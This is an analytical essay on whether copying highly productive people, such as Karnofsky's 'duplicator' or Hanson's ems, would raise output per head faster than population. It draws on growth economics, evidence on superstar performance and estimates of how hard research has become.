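# Productivity explosion or population explosion: what happens if the most productive people can be copied

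## The duplicator and the three meanings of the claim

The duplicator is a thought experiment about economic growth. A machine copies adults, with their skills and memories, and the question is how much richer a society with one would become. Economists have long argued over a milder version of this question, which is whether population growth makes people poorer, because they have to share land and machines, or richer, because some of them invent things that everybody can use. A duplicator would bring about both effects much faster and let society choose whom to add.

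Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would follow if people could transfer their minds to computers, where copying is fast and cheap. Hanson expected wages to fall and total wealth to rise. The name "duplicator" comes from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, in which a boy called Calvin walks into a machine and two Calvins walk out. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, used that machine to make a point about growth in *The Duplicator* (2021). The essay is part of a series arguing that this century could be the most important in history.

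Unlike the machine in the comic, which burns out after a few copies, Karnofsky's works quickly, on anyone who wants a copy, as many times as they like. The copies are healthy and function normally. A copy starts from either the original's present state of mind or an earlier one, so somebody could order a copy of themselves as they were on 1 January 2015. Each copy has a noticeable cost. The argument depends on that cost because if copies were free, their number would not depend on how much the economy produced, and there would be no particular reason for growth in output to increase the population.

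Biological cloning is a much weaker technology than the duplicator. A clone has the same DNA as the original but begins life as a baby, so anyone who cloned a great chemist would wait two decades or more for an adult who might have chosen another field and be only moderately talented at it. The duplicator also reproduces the effects of upbringing, schooling and thirty years of work. Its users could even choose the state in which each copy starts. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Karnofsky imagined employers starting every copy from a moment when the original had just come back from vacation and was keen to work.

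From this machine people have drawn a strong conclusion, that productivity would rise by more than population. The reasoning has four links:

1. People copy the most productive among them most.
2. The copies have ideas.
3. The ideas raise output, and some of them make the duplicator itself cheaper or faster.
4. The extra output pays for more copies, and the chain starts again.

Karnofsky's essay contains the middle of this chain and the return to the start: more ideas lead to more output, then more people, then more ideas. Karnofsky argues that this loop ran through most of history, until richer families stopped having more children, and that the duplicator would restore it. The essay covers the ends of the chain less fully. The people in its loop are all alike, and the copying of exceptional people appears only in examples, though Karnofsky says explicitly in the interview that an organisation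 would copy "whoever's already best". The essay's loop doesn't include an improving duplicator. That idea appears in the interview, where automated scientists reduce their own cost, and in a sequel on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, where simulated people design chips, direct mining robots and build solar panels, making room for more simulated people.

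Karnofsky's essay predicts an economy that doubles every year or every month, rather than every few decades as today's does, but it does not say whether output per person would grow faster than the number of people. Its drawings suggest that output per person would not. Two people start with two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so the harvest rises to eight units and the population grows to eight. Those eight people each have an idea that multiplies the harvest by one and a half, which results in 205 units of food for 205 people, still one unit each.

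The word "productivity" is part of the trouble. Karnofsky uses it to mean how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, which economists also call technology. That quantity can rise sharply while output per person stays the same.

### Why an idea is different from a tool

Take 100 people who make 100 units of goods a year, which is also where Karnofsky's own numerical example begins. Population (N) is 100, output (Y) is 100, and output per head (Y/N) is 1. The technology level (A) measures how much a given set of workers, with their tools and materials, can produce using the ideas known so far. If all workers are alike, and every newcomer gets the same tools and materials as everyone else, then

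Y = A × N,

and A starts at 1. Now copy everyone once and equip the copies. There are 200 people and 200 units, and output per head is still 1. If nobody equips the copies, 200 people have to make do with the tools of 100, and output per head falls.

Suppose next that someone builds a tool that makes its user 10% more productive. Output goes from 200 units to 200.1, because only one of the 200 workers has the tool. Suppose instead that someone finds a better method that makes anyone who knows it 10% more productive. Output goes to 220, because all 200 workers can use it. The method has to be found only once, but the economy would have to build 200 tools to get the same result, and another 200 the next time the population doubled.

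Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on this difference. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a loaf or a lathe, and nonrival if any number of people can use it at once, as with a design. Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the yearly output of storage without any new design work. If the firm had also doubled the design work, to 20,000 hours, and got a 30-megabyte drive from it, the two factories would produce three times the original storage, so doubling all the inputs would more than double the output.

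In symbols, let X stand for all the rival inputs together (workers, machines, materials) and let F(A, X) be the output they yield at technology level A. Multiply the rival inputs by m, and output rises m times:

F(A, mX) = m × F(A, X).

Multiply the ideas as well, and for any m above 1 output rises by more than that:

F(mA, mX) > m × F(A, X).

This is why more minds can raise output per head as well as total output. *Paul Romer* (Jones 2019), a review of the work that won Romer a Nobel prize, explains that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, because people don't have to divide that stock among themselves. Suppose every 100 people find one idea a year, and each idea adds 1% to what any worker can make. With 100 people, output per head grows by 1% a year. With 1,000 people, it grows by a little over 10%, because they find ten ideas a year and everyone can use all ten. Much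 of the argument depends on the generous assumption that ten times as many minds find ten times as many ideas. People also don't always use the ideas they could in principle share. Patents and secrecy restrict use, and Jones notes that people can lose an idea entirely, as they lost Roman concrete.

Under Romer's distinction between rival and nonrival goods, skills such as the ability to add are rival. Someone who can add cannot be in two places at once, the skill is lost when they die, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. With a duplicator, a second trained person would cost only the price of a copy, and a copy from an earlier state could restore a skill whose owner had died. The copies themselves would still be rival, because each could do only one job at a time and would need its own workspace and food.

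Another reason Romer's theory suits the duplicator better than it suits ordinary population growth is that the growth rate in his model depends on human capital, meaning education and training. A large population is not enough to produce growth. A duplicator would add people who are already trained, while a baby boom produces trained researchers only decades later, if at all.

### Weak, strong and per-human

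So copying can raise output per head. The claim that "productivity rises by more than population" can mean three quite different things, and whether it is true depends on which meaning we use.

On the weak reading, output rises by a larger factor than population, meaning that output per head rises at all. On the strong reading, output *per head* rises by a larger factor than population. On the per-human reading, output divided by the number of original humans rises, with the copies counted as equipment.

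Suppose the original 100 people become 1,000 and output rises from 100 units to 4,000. Population has grown by a factor of 10 and output by a factor of 40, so output per head has risen from 1 unit to 4. In the table, m is the factor by which population grows and h is the factor by which output per head grows, so total output grows by a factor of h × m.

| Reading | Holds if | Population up 10 times, output up 40 times |
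|---|---|---|
| Weak | h > 1 | 4 is more than 1: holds |
| Strong | h > m | 4 is less than 10: fails |
| Per-human | h × m > 1 | 40 is more than 1: holds |

In this example, the claim is therefore true under two of its readings and false under the strong one. The strong reading requires output to grow by more than the square of the population multiple. With ten times the people, output must grow more than 100-fold, to over 10,000 units, but in the example it reaches only 4,000. With a thousand times the people, it must grow more than a million-fold. The weak reading requires only some lasting gain in output per head, however large the population becomes.

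The per-human reading is very easy to satisfy. If the 900 copies never have a new idea and simply work as well as the originals did, total output and output per original human both rise tenfold. If crowding cuts output per head in half, output per original human still rises fivefold. The per-human reading doesn't require the feedback loop, the inventions or the improving machine. Output per original human rises for much the same reason that a farmer with ten tractors harvests more than a farmer with one.

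The strong reading is the literal one, since the claim is that the first rise is larger than the second. Much of the claim's appeal probably comes from the other two readings. Romer's argument about the second factory largely supports the weak reading, because if people, tools, land and energy all multiply together, a single useful idea is enough to raise output by more than population. That condition is hard to meet, since a machine for copying people does not copy land. The argument also does not show how much more output would rise than population, so it cannot settle whether the strong reading is true. That requires numbers on how many ideas the extra minds find and how much each is worth.

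### Do copies count as people?

Choosing between the per-human reading and the other two partly means choosing whom to count. The machine in the comic produces human adults who eat, rent flats and fill in census forms, so it seems fairly clear that any calculation of output per head would have to include them.

It is harder to say whether copies that run on computers count as population. Karnofsky thinks of them as simulations of particular people, and told 80,000 Hours that "digital people would be people too". The argument is that a simulation of Karnofsky, asked whether it was conscious, would process the same information as the original and answer yes for the same reasons, so it would be odd if consciousness depended on whether a mind ran on neurons or microchips. Karnofsky grants that nobody has settled what consciousness is, but still counts such minds as population in the essay's sequel,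 and expects their numbers to explode along with the economy.

Official statisticians, by contrast, treat artificial intelligence, the nearest thing that exists to copied people, as a produced asset, in the same broad family as buildings and machines. In June 2025 the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, the international standard for measuring output, income and wealth. The United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023) recommends classifying AI systems with computer software, which is a produced asset. The rule is based on a guidance note, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, which defines AI by its capacity to emulate human recognition, reasoning, communication and prediction. According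 to the note, AI does not fit easily into a category meant for the products of intellect, because it goes on to perform "tasks that ordinarily require human intelligence", so the note proposes widening the category.

A simulated person would fit that definition at least as well as a chatbot does. The accounts do not list a chemist's skill as an asset, because they exclude human capital. The same skill in software is an asset if a firm owns it, and a purchased service if the firm pays a subscription without a long-term contract. When a firm's own system improves with experience, the accounts record the gain as a larger flow of services from capital, and the number of people does not change. A country that ran a million copies of an automated researcher would add their product to its output but divide only by its human residents, so its published output per head would follow the per-human reading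 by default. The output figure would also be uncertain, since Coyle and Poquiz, in *Making AI Count*, list the valuation of AI investment and changes in quality among the things that official figures still capture badly.

Counting copies as equipment also means subtracting their upkeep. If each of the 900 copies in the example uses up one unit a year, 3,100 of the 4,000 units remain, or an average of 31 for each original human, down from a gross figure of 40. Hanson's forecast of lower wages and greater total wealth shows how much this average can differ from what people earn by working. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that flesh-and-blood humans might have trouble finding jobs in a world of digital people, but that someone with $100 in savings that kept pace with the markets might be unimaginably rich by digital people's standards. A human with no job and no savings would receive none of the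 output as wages or investment returns, however high the average rose.

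## Copying the most productive people

If copying a brilliant chemist costs the same as copying an average one, whoever pays for the copy has a reason to choose the brilliant one. Choosing the most productive people to copy raises average productivity even if no copy ever has a new idea. This selection effect comes from the first link in the chain, and simple algebra gives its size.

### A gain with a ceiling

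Go back to the 100 people who make 100 units a year. They average one unit each, but suppose that one of them makes q units. Now add copies of that person, and of nobody else, until the population is m times its original size. There are 100(m − 1) copies making q units each, and the original 100 people still make 100 units between them. Divide total output by the 100m people, and output per head is

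(1 + q(m − 1)) / m.

The average also equals q − (q − 1)/m. As the population grows, the subtracted term shrinks towards zero, so the average rises towards q without reaching it.

The weak reading holds as soon as anyone better than average steps into the machine. The strong reading asks for more. Output per head started at 1, so it has to end up above m, which means that

1 + q(m − 1) > m².

Take 1 from both sides, and the right-hand side becomes m² − 1, or (m − 1)(m + 1). Dividing both sides by m − 1 leaves

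q > m + 1.

Suppose the person in the machine is five times as productive as the average, so that q = 5.

| Population multiple (m) | Output per head | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | holds |
| 3 | 3.67 | holds |
| 4 | 4 | fails (a tie) |
| 10 | 4.6 | fails |
| 100 | 4.96 | fails |

The literal claim is true for a while. Doubling the population with copies of this one person triples output per head. By the time the population has quadrupled, output per head has no longer grown by a larger factor than the population. After that, nearly all of the selection effect is used up, and going from 10 to 20 times the original population raises output per head only from 4.6 to 4.8 times the original average. If q is 2 or less, the strong reading fails from the first copy. For it to hold at a thousand times the original population, the person copied would have to be more than 1,001 times as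 productive as the average.

In this calculation, copying the most productive people raises average productivity without making anyone more productive, just as a basketball team entering a room raises the average height without anyone growing taller. A second group of equally productive copies raises the average much less, as a second team of the same height would.

Further gains require someone better to copy, and Karnofsky suggests that this person could be one of the copies. If many copies of the singer Beyoncé lived different lives and studied different genres, people would probably prefer one copy's music to the original's, and that copy could then make copies of herself. But each round of picking the best copy would probably raise productivity less than the original choice did, because the copies all start with the same talent and can differ only through what happens to them afterwards.

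### How much better the best people are

The outcome now depends on q. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) has the largest collection of evidence, with 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In 186 of the samples, a power law fitted performance better than the bell curve that personnel psychologists had usually assumed. Under a power law, most people are below average and a few are very far above it.

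Their biggest study counted papers by 490,185 researchers in the top five journals of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. In agriculture, a bell curve predicts that about 35 authors would have more than 9.5 papers, but 460 had ten or more. Across all the fields, the top 5% of researchers produced 26% of the output, or about 5.2 times the average per person. The top 1% produced 10%, or ten times the average. If q is 10, the strong reading holds until the population is nine times its original size.

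These ratios could be too low or too high. The sample leaves out every researcher who published nothing in those journals, so the gap between the best and the whole profession must be wider. But each author gets full credit for each paper, even with many coauthors, which overstates the output of people who run large laboratories. Some of the lead is also luck, which copying a person does not reproduce. If chance accounts for half of the top 5%'s lead over the average, q drops from 5.2 to 3.1, and the strong reading fails once the population has slightly more than doubled.

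*On the Distribution of Job Performance*, a reply in the same journal, objects more broadly that the extreme skew may come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. It sets out seven conditions a measure should meet before researchers use it to infer the shape of the distribution, including that it reflect what people do and combine several kinds of behaviour. A count of Emmy nominations does badly on both. This matters for the duplicator because a copy would behave like the original but might not receive as many nominations.

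Pay can be a misleading measure of talent, even though employers have every reason to find out what people are worth. Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that very small differences in talent can produce very large differences in earnings. Suppose a million listeners each want one recording, and would pay $10 for the best singer's or $9.80 for the runner-up's. If recordings cost nothing to reproduce, the best singer can charge just under 20 cents and win every customer, even if the runner-up gives recordings away. The best singer then earns nearly $200,000 and the runner-up earns nothing, although their recordings differ in value by only 2%.

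Rosen's theory is one explanation for why differences in pay near the top "eclipse any apparent differences in skill" (Scheuer and Werning, 2015). Autor (2026) uses broadcast television as a test case in *Superstars & Mediocrities*, lecture slides for economics students at MIT. Television let entertainers who had played to live audiences of a few hundred reach many times more people, without any change in their talent. Incomes at the very top jumped, performers just below gained much less, and average ones lost out.

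Robin Hanson's blog post *Boost For Being Best* nevertheless uses wages to estimate q for the best person in the world. The largest of 10 billion random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. Hanson applies this to the distribution of wages and finds that the world's best person at a given task is four to five times as productive as the median worker, but only a little over 3% more productive than the second best. The first figure depends heavily on the assumed spread of wages. Each standard deviation multiplies productivity by the same amount, so doubling the spread squares the answer, and "four to five times" becomes 16 to 25 times. Hanson also notes that most real distributions have thicker tails than the bell curve. The second figure suggests that society would lose little if the best person refused to be copied and the runner-up agreed.

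Oddly, Hanson's estimate puts the best person alive no higher than the top 5% of authors in O'Boyle and Aguinis's count. Neither number is probably very reliable as a general value of q. A value of 5 is reasonable for someone very good and 10 is defensible for some kinds of work, but no estimate here is close to 1,001.

A person can also contribute through their effect on colleagues' work, which their own output may not show. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, measured this effect on co-authors. From a list of 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, they picked out 112 who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research, and compared their co-authors with similar co-authors of elite scientists who had lived. After a death, the co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.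 Output fell by 12.2% among co-authors working on the topics closest to the dead scientist's.

Azoulay and colleagues found that co-authors' losses were larger where other scientists had cited the star heavily, but not where the star had sat on grant review panels or had co-authors who did. This suggests that the co-authors were missing the star's ideas more than the star's favours, although the test could not exclude some favours, such as influence over journal editors. The average star had 47 co-authors, so a loss of 5 to 8% for each adds up to the work of between two and four people, on top of whatever the star would have written alone.

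The deaths show what happens when the number of stars falls from one to zero, but a duplicator would raise it from one to two. We therefore can't simply add those two to four people to q for every copy. The co-authors already have the star's ideas, and a copy would start with the same ones, so more copies would help mainly if they found new colleagues to talk to.

Eminent scientists can also keep others out of their fields. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 eminent scientists and found that after a scientist died, collaborators published less in the field, while non-collaborators published 8.6% more articles. These outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a leader who is still around. If so, a machine that kept multiple copies of every leader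 around could discourage outsiders' contributions, which would not show up in a count of the leaders' own papers.

### Why a few hundred originals might be enough

The most detailed answer to how many different people would be copied, if selection works at all, concerns a technology similar to the duplicator. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains that behave as those humans would. All the copies of one original form a "clan". Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he estimated that most ems would be copies of a few hundred humans, out of perhaps ten billion available.

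Less productive workers have jobs because the best workers are in limited supply, and copying removes that limit. A hospital today hires its fifth-choice surgeon because the first four are busy. If the first choice could be in every operating theatre at once, the fifth could compete only on price, and copies of the first could match that price because they cost no more to run.

Training also favors large clans. An employer can train one em for a job and then copy it as often as necessary, so the cost per worker falls as the clan grows. A small clan has to recover the same training and marketing costs from fewer workers. Hanson adds that employers would want trainees to vary a lot, so that they could train many and copy only the best, but would want workers to vary very little. Familiarity would also help large clans, because everybody would know what a "John" is like to work with, and the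 large clans, knowing one another well, would discriminate against strangers.

A thousand originals can cover many occupations, and according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, Hanson thinks that number would supply all the variation in values and productivity that the em economy needs. The claim applies to each task separately, so no one person has to be best at everything. The formula above still holds if q is the average advantage of whoever is best at each job, as long as society adds copies in the proportions in which it needs the jobs done.

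The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2016, accepted that employers would copy a tiny, hand-picked group but disagreed with Hanson about who would be in it. Caplan expected "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who were content to serve an employer without complaint. In a separate Econlib dispute over whether owners would use pain to make ems work, Hanson said that the best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that threats of pain are not what drives such people.

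The two descriptions overlap, since Hanson's ems are workaholics who put in perhaps 12 hours a day. Long hours alone can't raise q very high. Someone of average skill who works 12 hours a day produces one and a half times as much as someone who works eight, and working all 24 hours would only triple output. Docility matters more in determining who gets copied. The pool consists of the most productive people among the willing, which excludes brilliant people who hate the thought of working alongside 10,000 replicas of themselves.

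### What copying leaves scarce

So far, this report has assumed that every copy is as productive as the original. Karnofsky supports this assumption with examples of well-known people. He argues that much of today's economy revolves around making the most of "scarce human capital", meaning people so much in demand that others spend their working lives protecting their time. Copies of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could work at every level of the company and make the decisions he would make. Copies of the US president could meet any voter who asked. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, the biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for.

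One reader of the essay objected that several of these people are in demand because there is only one of them. People want to meet Pichai because he runs Google, so a copy of him in a middle-management job wouldn't satisfy that demand. Meeting a former president would presumably mean less if there were a thousand copies. The reader thought it would be better to copy someone unknown who is extraordinarily good at the work itself.

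Another reader replied that a company could give every copy the chief executive's authority. When a customer updates a credit card on a website, any one of many identical servers can make the change. Likewise, any copy of Pichai could sign the cheque to buy a company, and Google would honour it. The objector answered that such servers share a database, while people diverge once copied, so sooner or later copy 42 would overrule a decision by copy 35 without knowing why copy 35 had made it. The reply was to stop the copies from learning, or to synchronise their memories, on the grounds that any machine able to copy a mind could surely do this as well.

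Karnofsky's duplicator has no such feature, but its users can start a copy from an earlier state, which partly makes up for this. Hanson expects "spurs", copies made at the start of a working day and retired or ended by its close, to do most em work. A spur of a chief executive could differ from the original by one day's experience at most. This may be practical with ems, but doing the same with flesh-and-blood adults would add another retired person to support every day.

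The reply seems right about trust. An ordinary deputy may misjudge what the boss wants, or want something else, and firms work hard to guard against both. A fresh copy has the boss's judgement and, at first, the boss's aims. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families or even identical twins. The same loyalty creates a problem, because he also expects favouritism to be worse within clans than within families, and to need strong rules against it. A board might reasonably worry if the chief executive, the auditors and the head of every division were copies of the same person.

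The objection still holds in a narrower form. Copies of a chief executive can all bring the same judgement to product plans, but only one can have the final say when two divisions want the same budget. So the second Pichai is worth less than the first, though quite possibly more than the vice-president who would otherwise have the job, and the five-hundredth is worth less again. If early copies are five times as productive as the average worker and later ones only one and a half times, output per head falls towards 1.5 times the average worker's as more copies are made. The long-run ceiling therefore depends on the value of q for the last copies made, which is hard to infer from the original's record.

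The gains from copying a star are similarly limited, because a single recording by Beyoncé can already reach every listener on earth. A copy of her could make more albums but would not add listeners. Karnofsky partly concedes this when he writes that the copies could make as many albums "as the market could support". A copy could perform in Lagos on the night the original performs in London, which would benefit the audience in Lagos. But much of a star's earnings comes from being the singer everybody prefers. In the example of the two singers, the best singer's copy would be a perfect substitute for the best singer. If the two competed on price, the price would fall to nothing. Listeners would keep the 20 cents, but they would have no more good music to hear than before unless the copy wrote something new.

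Copying is most severely limited where success depends on rank, and measures of this kind appear throughout the evidence on performance. O'Boyle and Aguinis measured politicians by how often they won election. Of the 8,976 people who had served in the US House of Representatives, 173 had served more than 13 terms, whereas a bell curve would predict at most 13 people. A thousand copies of the most successful of them would still be competing for 435 seats. Award nominations are limited in the same way, and so, to some extent, are papers in the top five journals, which have limited space. Doubling the number of excellent authors would raise the standard of papers in those journals or push good papers into other journals, but it would not double the number of papers in the top five. A count of wins can be used to rank people, but it is rather little evidence of how much a copy of the winner would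 add to total output.

O'Boyle and Aguinis suggest that elite performers may develop only in lively surroundings, and that isolating them or grouping several together could hamper them. Hanson's solution is to copy whole teams, which keeps working relationships intact but makes q depend on the team's average productivity. Suppose a star with a productivity of 5 needs four assistants who produce one unit each. The team makes nine units with five people, so its q is 1.8, and the strong reading fails at the first copy. To do better, society would have to find excellent assistants as well, and five outstanding people who work well together are harder to find than one.

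Doudna is the strongest of Karnofsky's examples, because her copies could do real work on a backlog of untried experiments without taking anything away from the original. But her high q is specific to her field. Karnofsky also imagines copies of Doudna working in physics and computer science, where they would start as gifted beginners.

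## How more minds produce better technology

Once society has copied the best person for every job, output per head can keep rising only if the technology level, A, rises. The earlier example, in which ten times as many people found ten times as many ideas, assumed that researchers never repeat one another's work and that ideas stay equally easy to find as the economy advances. Economists relax both assumptions with a single equation.

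### The equation for new ideas

The economist Charles Jones published the standard version in 1995:

yearly gain in A = δ × N^λ × A^(1 − β).

N is population, which can stand in for the number of researchers as long as a fixed share of people do research. The constant δ (delta) sets how productive research is overall.

The overlap exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage by which new ideas per year rise when research effort rises by 1%. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they find only 41% more, because some of them make the same discoveries or try the same approaches that fail.

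The difficulty exponent β (beta) measures how strongly growth slows as technology advances and researchers use up the easy ideas. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ × N^λ / A^β.

If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers adds the same percentage to A every year. If β is above 0, that percentage falls as technology improves. Once A has doubled, the percentage is half as large if β is 1 and an eighth as large if β is 3.

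Karnofsky allows for some of this slowdown. In the harvest drawings, early ideas each double the crop and later ones multiply it by one and a half, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.4. If β were 3, the fourfold rise in A from the first two ideas would reduce the effect of each later idea to about a sixty-fourth, so each would increase the harvest by between 1 and 2%. The second round of ideas would then raise the harvest from eight units to about nine, instead of to 205.

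More researchers can offset the growing difficulty. Suppose population grows by 1% a year, so that N^λ grows by about λ%. The growth rate of A stays constant only if A^β, on the bottom of the fraction, also grows by λ%, which happens when A itself grows by λ/β%. So in the long run

growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of population.

If every newcomer gets the same equipment as everyone else, output per head rises in proportion to A. The weak reading of the claim holds for any λ above 0, because each new idea raises output per head a little. The strong reading, in which output per head grows by more than population, holds only if λ is larger than β.

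An economy might not settle at this steady rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) derives the same dependence on population growth, but shows that innovation can alternate between high and low periods if existing knowledge makes new discoveries much harder and old knowledge goes out of date. Le Van and colleagues describe their parameter values as a theoretical stress test, so the cycles are a possibility rather than a forecast.

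### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known attempt to measure the difficulty is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divide the growth rate of a technology by the number of people working to improve it, and call the result research productivity. If ideas were as easy to find as ever, research productivity would stay constant, and twice as many researchers would produce twice the growth rate.

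The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of about 35% a year. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper also covers the US economy as a whole. It measures research effort as spending on research and other intellectual products, divided by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, effort rose 23-fold while the growth rate of technology fell by a little less than half, so research productivity fell 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

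The working paper calculates β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in technology. For chips, that is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the economy, it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, which gives 3.4 with more exact figures. The productivity of chip research has fallen quickly because chips have improved so fast, not because each improvement makes the next one unusually hard.

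| What researchers improved | β | Long-run effect of doubling research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 32 times |
| Sales of US listed firms, over three decades | 1.1 | 1.9 times |
| Technology in the whole US economy | 3.4 | 1.2 times |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 1.1 to 1.2 times |

The last column follows from the equation with λ set to 1. If β for the whole economy were 0.2, as it is for transistor counts, technology would grow five times as fast as population, and the strong reading would hold easily. But doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double its owner's productivity, so 0.2 can't be used as the economy's β.

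The economy-wide figure depends somewhat on the choice of wage measure. College graduates may be less able on average now that more people attend college, in which case pay for researchers of a given ability has risen faster than the average graduate's pay. Bloom and colleagues' 2019 online appendix adds 1% a year to wage growth to allow for this, and gets a β of 2.5. Using output per person instead of wages gives 2.6. A later review, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021), puts β at about 3.

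All these estimates assume that λ is 1, but the long-run formula depends on the ratio of λ to β, which is about the same for other values of λ. US research effort grew by 4.3% a year while technology grew by about 1.5%, so the ratio is about a third. If human researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that λ is 0.5, β must be about 1.5 to fit the same history, and the ratio is still about a third. This ratio already includes the ordinary amount of duplication among researchers who are different people.

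Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that the finding depends on how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. Under their definition, a constant flow of ideas produces a constant percentage growth rate. A discovery that adds ten bushels an acre therefore counts as a smaller idea if the field already yields 150 bushels an acre than if it yields 50. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, remarking that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. With a β of 3, however, even absolute gains become harder as A rises, because the exponent on A in the original equation is 1 − 3, or −2. The duplicator argument also depends only on how much technology a given amount of effort produces, which the definition of an idea does not change.

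A more serious worry is that some of the lost productivity may have nothing to do with difficulty. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position. Copies who worked for rival firms would presumably do the same, unless they held back because of their shared loyalties.

### A thousand times as many people

With λ at 1 and β at 3, multiplying the population by 1,000 multiplies technology in the long run by the cube root of 1,000, which is 10. Total output rises 10,000-fold, which is more than enough for the weak reading, but the strong reading requires a rise of more than a million-fold. The lowest and highest estimates of β for the economy, 2.5 and 3.4, give technology levels about 16 and 8 times as high, so output falls short of the strong reading with either estimate.

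"In the long run" means compared with what the original population would have achieved by the same date. The original 100 people's technology grows by 1% in a year. With β at 3, each year of research by a fixed number of people adds the same amount to the cube of A. If the duplicator turns the 100 people into 100,000 overnight, they therefore do a thousand years' worth of the original group's research in their first year.

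| Years after copying | A with 100 people | A with 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 14.4 |

After a century the larger group is about nine times as advanced as the smaller one would have been, and the ratio slowly approaches ten. Much of the gain comes in the first few years, at least if experiments can be run as fast as people plan them. If the copying then stopped, output per head would take about 33 million years to reach 1,000 times its starting level.

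A society with a duplicator could do much better by copying only researchers. Jones notes that the world has more than seven billion people but fewer than ten million full-time researchers. Multiplying ten million researchers by 1,000 would add about ten billion people, raising the population from seven billion to 17 billion, a factor of 2.4. Technology would still rise tenfold. The same seven billion people would make goods with ten times the technology, so total output would rise tenfold and output per head by a factor of about 4.1. Output per head would therefore grow more than population, so the strong reading holds.

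This gain has a limit too. Once there are more than about 1,700 times as many researchers as today, nearly everyone added is a researcher who also needs a share of the output, and the strong reading fails again. Ordinary economies have been raising the research share more gently for decades. Jones attributes perhaps 45% of recent US growth in income per person to the rising share of people in research, and only about 20% to population growth. Jones points out that this share must eventually level off, after which technology can grow only at the rate set by λ, β and population growth.

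The result also depends heavily on λ. If copied researchers thought so much alike that their work overlapped and λ was 0.5, while β stayed at 3, a thousandfold increase would raise technology only 3.2-fold. Output per head would then rise by 30% while population rose 2.4-fold.

### Do copies have the same ideas?

Suppose a chemist is equally likely to start on a problem with any of ten approaches. Ten copies who choose independently will try between six and seven different approaches on average. A hundred copies will almost certainly try all ten, but at least 90 of them will repeat another copy's attempt. If the copies agree beforehand who will try what, ten are enough. Coordination can therefore prevent much of the overlap, and copies should be good at it. But if the solution is an eleventh approach that this chemist would never consider, coordination won't help, and society needs a different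 chemist.

Language models allow a rough test, since anyone can run the same model many times on the same question. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single model tends to repeat itself and that different models give similar answers. In one test, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the 1,250 answers fell into two main clusters.

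*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this result. Its reproduction collected 50 answers per topic from each of 15 models, across 12 topics, and grouped them by meaning with three clustering methods. Every topic had more than two clusters. The paper also objects that answers to one question will always be somewhat similar because they are about the same thing. A fair test would compare them with answers to the same question that express clearly different ideas.

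That objection seems right, and it weakens the most striking number, but it does not establish that the models are as varied as a crowd of people would be. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways of prompting models to be more creative and found that specific briefs and keywords made individual ideas more novel. But the models' solutions stayed within a shared range and skewed heavily towards digital technology. A user who wants one good idea may be delighted with the result, but a firm that asks 10,000 times gets less variety than that number suggests.

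The training that makes models helpful may be part of the cause. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites a finding by West and Potts that models with this training do worse than "base" models, which lack it, on tasks that call for unpredictable answers. It also cites a contrary result, that the trained models can do better when the quality of the answers counts too. The second measure is more useful for research, since a thousand different bad ideas would not raise A.

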